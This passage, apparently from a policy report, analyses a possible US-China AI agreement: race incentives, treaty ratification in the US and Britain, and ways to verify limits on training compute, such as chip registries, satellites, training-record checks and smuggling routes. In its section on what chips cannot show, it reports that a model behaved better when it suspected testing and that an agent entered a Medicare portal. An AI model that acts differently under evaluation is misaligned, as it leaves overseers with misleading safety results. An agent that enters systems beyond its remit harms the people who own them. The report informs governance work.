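Senior American officials mostly talk as if they were in the first game. In his interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. On this view, a lead is very valuable and falling behind is the worst outcome.

Each government has also suspected that calls for restraint were a trick to make it hold back alone. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for tighter regulation of frontier development, which he said would require the US and China to cooperate. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" that would help the United States. Both governments softened their language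 before the summit. Amodei wants cooperation and also wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power, so he seems to think both the prize and the danger are large.

MIRI, which drafted the treaty with the strictest training ceiling, rejects the first game's payoffs. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, winning the race would be no better than losing it. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat, but it would still have to worry about a rival that did not believe it.

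Several experts who know the talks well say that the two governments distrust each other but could still make some progress. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman said that unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University rest on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) argues from the Chinese side that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. A paper published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that one country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack by the other. Such a mistake would benefit neither country, regardless of which is ahead in AI.

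The two governments appear to be racing. Besides the new chip restrictions, the United States and eight partners agreed in November to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own. But their conduct doesn't show which game they are in, because countries that distrust each other race in both.

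Evidence about the payoffs is more useful. They depend on how long a lead lasts and how likely the leader is to lose control of its own systems. At hacking, the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, and a lead that short is worth less than a permanent one. Recursive self-improvement could change this if it let the leader pull further ahead each month. The incidents of 2026 and the warning from AISI's directors both make racing alone look less attractive than it did in 2025, but the directors were highly uncertain, and a government that wants to race can point to that uncertainty.

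Both governments would have to change their minds about the value of racing alone. If China valued it at 3 and the United States still valued it at 5, the United States would race, and China, expecting this, would race too.

Washington and Beijing may also accept limits on some subjects but not others. Neither gains much by letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, which helps explain why Biden and Xi could agree to keep that decision under human control. But both expect to gain a great deal from stronger models. One Chinese scholar, quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends cooperating on narrow areas of shared risk, such as exchanges on safety evaluation and communication about incidents. The September text contains roughly these measures.

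### Approval in Washington

Even if Trump agreed to a limit, he might not be able to bind his successors. Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present approve it. With all 100 voting, 34 senators can block one, and neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s.

The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, with 48 votes in favour. In 2012 a UN convention on the rights of disabled people fell five votes short of the required two-thirds majority, although its drafters had borrowed heavily from American law. Opponents argued that the convention threatened American sovereignty, and they would probably say the same about an AI treaty.

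Presidents therefore make most international agreements in other ways. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers. This needs only a majority in each chamber, though ending debate in the Senate often takes 60 votes. A president can also make an executive agreement alone, using powers that the Constitution or an existing statute provides.

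A duty to pass on incident reports might need only an executive agreement, since the White House already tells companies to report to it. A ceiling on training would be much harder to adopt. Federal law bars the president from limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an Act of Congress, and senators would ask whether a model that can break into power grids counts as an armament.

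Executive agreements are easy to undo. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again in January 2026. If Trump accepted a similar agreement at Manchester in November 2027, his successor could abandon it 14 months later.

A treaty approved by the Senate would not be much harder for a president to leave. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump left the one banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president needs such a vote to leave a treaty.

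A statute would last longer, because a president cannot repeal it alone. Congress would probably have to pass one anyway. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts cannot enforce some treaties until Congress turns them into domestic law. Without a statute, a treaty might bind the United States without legally limiting which models OpenAI could train. The bills now before Congress show how hard it would be to pass one.

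China has no comparable obstacle. Important treaties are ratified by the Standing Committee of its legislature, which does not defy the Communist Party's leaders. Xi could get a treaty ratified more reliably than Trump, but he could also abandon it without facing a hostile legislature or an independent court.

### Approval in London

British ministers negotiate, sign and ratify treaties on behalf of the Crown. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, they must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification in that time, ministers must explain why they still want to proceed, and the Commons gets another 21 sitting days to object. It can keep voting against ratification and so delay a treaty indefinitely. If only the House of Lords votes against ratification, ministers must explain why they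 want to proceed, but they can then ratify the treaty.

This is a weak check. The Act does not guarantee a debate or a vote, and in its first 15 years the Commons never used it to block a treaty. The Act also does not apply to political commitments, so Burnham could agree to the Manchester Compact without showing it to Parliament first.

Ratification alone would not change what companies must do. In Britain a treaty has no effect in domestic law until Parliament legislates, and governments usually pass the necessary law before ratifying so that they are not in breach from the first day. Suppose ministers signed an incident treaty at Manchester in November 2027 and put it before Parliament in January. The 21 sitting days would take about five weeks, but the Act requiring Halyard to report the break-in at Leeds could take a year or more. Ministers could save most of that time by getting a domestic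 reporting law passed before the summit.

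## Could anyone check that the rules were being kept?

Governments could already check some limits on AI hardware, because satellites can find most large data centres and inspectors can count the chips inside. But they can't yet show a rival what those chips are computing without exposing commercial or military secrets. Even perfect monitoring of chips would not show whether a model is safe.

### Why most proposals watch chips

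Hardware is easier to monitor than algorithms or data, which an engineer can copy onto a drive and carry out of the building. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, and cooling equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that outsiders can detect these things and that governments can restrict who buys the chips. The hardware also comes from few suppliers. According to a United Nations science brief (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the high-speed memory that goes with them.

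The size of a training run determines how many chips a cheat has to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. On 1,000 chips it takes nearly eight years, by which time the model would be hopelessly out of date. The last column of the table repeats the sum for 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

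| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power needed | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | nearly 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 9½ months |

A government would have to hide about 8,000 chips to break a 10²⁶ limit within a year, but only about 80 to break MIRI's limit in the same time. The strictest treaties would therefore be the hardest to check.

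Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend several independent layers of checks, since every method has gaps.

| Method | What exists | What is still a prototype or proposal | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Trade data and partial private counts | A complete registry; location checks | Where a country's computing power is |
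| Satellites and power monitoring | Images and electricity records | Reliable ways to tell AI training from other heavy use | Little that it cannot already see |
| Data-centre inspection | Visits and chip counts | Inspections that could defeat active deception | The site's layout and security |
| Checks of training records | Small trials | A neutral computing cluster for frontier models | The model, code and data, if the cluster leaks |
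| Devices on or near chips | Counters and secure modes in some chips | Tamper-resistant meters; network taps | Potentially everything the chips process |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Spies, interviews and tip-offs | International protection for informants | Whatever the source knows |

### Finding the chips

A registry would track each AI chip from the factory through every sale until its destruction. Epoch AI has made a start using public information, tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. It placed only 15% of the chips in particular data centres, although it looked only for large ones. Further work could probably identify the owners of many of the other 4.5 million chips, but about a million might stay unaccounted for.

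A chip could also help to prove its location. A server in a known place sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply reaches a server in London within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and cannot be in Shanghai. One estimate cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is that a network of these servers would cost under $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the American think tank IAPS, treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify, and this check covers only location.

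Inspectors can look for data centres by satellite without anyone's permission. In one small test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed every smaller one. A 10 MW site holds about 10,000 H100s and stands out because it has large cooling towers beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to spot because it can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records can help identify the larger sites, but smelters and paper mills also draw steady power all day, and no published study shows how many false alarms they would cause.

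These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* accepts that a determined government might conceal 10,000 chips or even, with difficulty, 100,000. A site with 8,000 chips could break a 10²⁶ limit in a year, and it is just below the size that satellites reliably find even without concealment. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres later.

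### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors inside a declared data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers and confirm that a hall is switched off, all without new technology. But they would need records of the work to tell whether chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, because the chips look the same in both cases.

A verifier can check such records by repeating part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data used between them. The verifier starts from one saved copy, reruns the next stretch of training, and checks whether the result matches the following copy. Repeating 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or a month on 1,000 chips, so the verifier needs a substantial cluster of its own. Both sides also have to trust that the cluster will correctly report whether the records match and reveal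 nothing else.

Cryptography might eventually make the neutral cluster unnecessary. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This works for modest computations, but the proofs for a frontier training run would take far too much computing power.

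Records also cover only the work a developer declares, so a verifier has to add up that work and compare it with what the chips could have done, perhaps using power meters. In a month, 100,000 chips can perform about 10²⁶ operations. If the measurement is uncertain by 5%, 5 × 10²⁴ operations could go unnoticed, which is a small part of a frontier run but five times MIRI's ceiling.

Devices on the chips could narrow this margin. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. By one estimate, secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Suspicion is as big an obstacle as engineering, because Nvidia is American and Chinese officials would worry that a meter inside its chips could send extra information to Washington or shut the chips down.

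Devices outside the chips avoid some of that suspicion, because both sides could examine them before installation. A network tap, for example, copies the traffic between chips so that a trusted cluster can compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for such a device and leaves the search for hidden chips to other methods.

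Some engineers have begun building verification devices. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the devices and publishes the results, including failures. Both firms have an interest in being optimistic about this technology, so the attackers' results will be stronger evidence than the firms' own descriptions. A rack typically holds a few dozen chips, and a frontier cluster holds more than a thousand times as many.

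Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Even if that effort had begun in July 2025, when they wrote, it would not finish until about 2030. A year later, Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, still described the work as that of a small group of engineers.

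### Whistleblowers and spies

A secret cluster of 10,000 chips needs builders, electricians and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence the verification layers closest to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work. Whistleblowers take a high personal risk. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A Chinese engineer who reported a hidden data centre could expect no better treatment, and an American who exposed a military one would also face prosecution.

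Weak methods can add up if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that satellites, chip records and informants each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden cluster. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66,

which is above the one-half that restraint required in the simple race between Washington and Beijing. But the sum assumes that the methods are independent. A government that controls the site, the power company and the workers' passports could defeat all three at once.

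### What chips cannot show

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers could prove a company kept to a limit on training and still know very little about how dangerous its model is.

Weapons inspectors had an easier task than AI inspectors would. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, which carried three warheads instead of one, and inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can detect a dangerous AI model, and although researchers are learning to read the internal workings of neural networks, their methods are not reliable enough for experts from rival countries to accept the results.

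Chip monitoring is also bad at showing how a company uses its own models. One claim Amodo hopes to make provable is that a set of chips is only running a model, not training one. But an AI agent that designs experiments for its successor is only running, so a laboratory could pass the test honestly while pursuing the recursive self-improvement that Burnham and Casar want to forbid. Similarly, a device on the chips would not have distinguished the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal from any other agent browsing the web.

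Checking research therefore depends more on people and paperwork. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and says some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. A laboratory's government would refuse to allow a search under warrant because the inspector could read the laboratory's plans.

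Verification can improve safety tests by confirming which model was tested. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) includes certified evaluations among its goals, and a certificate could prove that testers saw the model customers now use rather than a safer version, but it couldn't prove that the test was any good. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra usually did at AISI, the result will be misleading even though the certificate is genuine.

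### Smuggling and other ways round

Smuggling is the best-documented weakness. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, and that it stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of the inspections were blocked by the company. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating.

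Huang also said that computers often sat in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up. A location check works only on a chip that is switched on, so until then somebody has to open the box to check. A treaty inspector would need the power to insist on this, which Nvidia did not have.

Some developers can use the chips remotely, without moving them. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this with advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A registry would show those chips in their correct locations, but not who was using them. Only the data centre's customer records could reveal that, and a customer can use another company to hide its identity.

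A treaty would change China's incentives, because China would have promised to declare its chips rather than only being subject to American controls. But sellers' records would not include chips already smuggled into the country, so the first declaration would be the hardest to check.

As algorithms improve, a cheat needs a smaller cluster. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, then a model that takes 100,000 chips one month to train today will take about 33,000 chips next year and 11,000 the year after. Soon after that, the cluster would fall below 10,000 chips, the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. A treaty could lower its ceiling, but its inspectors would then have to search for smaller and smaller sites.

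A cheat could also spread the training over many sites. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each could in theory finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in the same 29 days, and none of them would stand out from the air. In practice, sending updates between distant sites slows training. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but frontier models are far larger. Extra sites also mean more staff who know the secret and more data traffic for spies to notice.

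Open-weight models create a different problem. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. AISI measured a somewhat longer gap in hacking ability. Training an open-weight model takes as large a cluster as training a closed one, so a ceiling would cover both equally well if China accepted it.

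Verification mostly stops working once people have downloaded a model's weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Even MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, enough to reach the draft's limit on refining an existing model in about six months.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological inspections

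Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for AI verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks uranium and plutonium through declared plants, much as a registry would track chips. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places, but each country decides whether to accept it. The hard part of tracking chips would also be finding those a state had not declared.

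The nuclear comparison also makes AI's prospects look better than they are, because the IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China are exempt and open only some civilian sites to inspectors. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would have to visit those two countries first. The 1987 missile treaty is a closer precedent. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

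Chemical weapons inspectors have more experience of protecting commercial secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a factory may cover sensitive equipment if it offers another way to show it is obeying the rules. Data-centre owners would want a similar right. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. Yet Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, used sarin in 2017, according to international investigators. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but in the convention's first 25 years none did, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

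Negotiators spent six years trying to give the Biological Weapons Convention an inspectorate, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. They had a point about detection, since a small laboratory can use much the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons.

Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because it takes a large facility and a great deal of power. Refining a downloaded model is closer to biological research. A treaty covering both would be well verified for training but almost unverified for refining.

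### Must verification come first?

Many specialists think an agreement must wait for verification, or at least depend on it. *AI needs trust*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AI arms control will fail if nobody can check commitments. In July 2026 leading figures at the main developers said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace frontier AI deliberately, and asked Washington to support work on them (Fortune (2026)). The case for requiring verification is strongest for a ceiling on training, because a government that stopped while its rival secretly continued might never catch up.

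A pause without those tools is possible but crude. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, expects that governments would have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would then let the centres reopen for permitted work. An agreement therefore doesn't strictly depend on these tools, but without them few governments would accept the shutdowns except in an emergency.

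In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact that would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust. Each side would still need to see the other's warning signs and verify that its brakes had worked.

The history of nuclear testing better supports those who would start early. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the American and Soviet dispute of early 1963 over a ban on all tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They dropped the full ban, and that August agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions without entering its territory. Testing then moved underground and continued for decades. An early AI agreement could likewise push developers towards smaller data centres if it limited only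 large, visible ones.

In 1974 the two governments went further and agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, before settling how to measure each other's explosions. Both said they would respect the limit, but American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, partly because they overestimated the size of its tests. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and two years later the treaty entered into force with stronger verification. Agreeing early had produced a limit, but also years of accusations that better instruments could have prevented.

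The more a government would lose if the other side cheated, the more it needs good ways to check compliance before an agreement starts. An agreement to report incidents could start soon, since a government would lose little if its rival hid some. The victim of a break-in can also sometimes expose a failure to report it, as Hugging Face could have done, although a victim may not notice the intrusion or know whose model was responsible.

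The United States and China could copy the 1988 experiment on a small scale, with one rack of chips in each country and no secret models on either. They would be starting from very little. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya's report on a workshop of about 40 people in California, described China's community of treaty-verification researchers as "essentially nonexistent", though there are now signs of one. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 by Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western authors, set out possible approaches and called for further research and testing with public authorities and industry. Baker and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes help to fund and run pilots, which Britain could do through AISI without waiting for a treaty or a frontier developer of its own.
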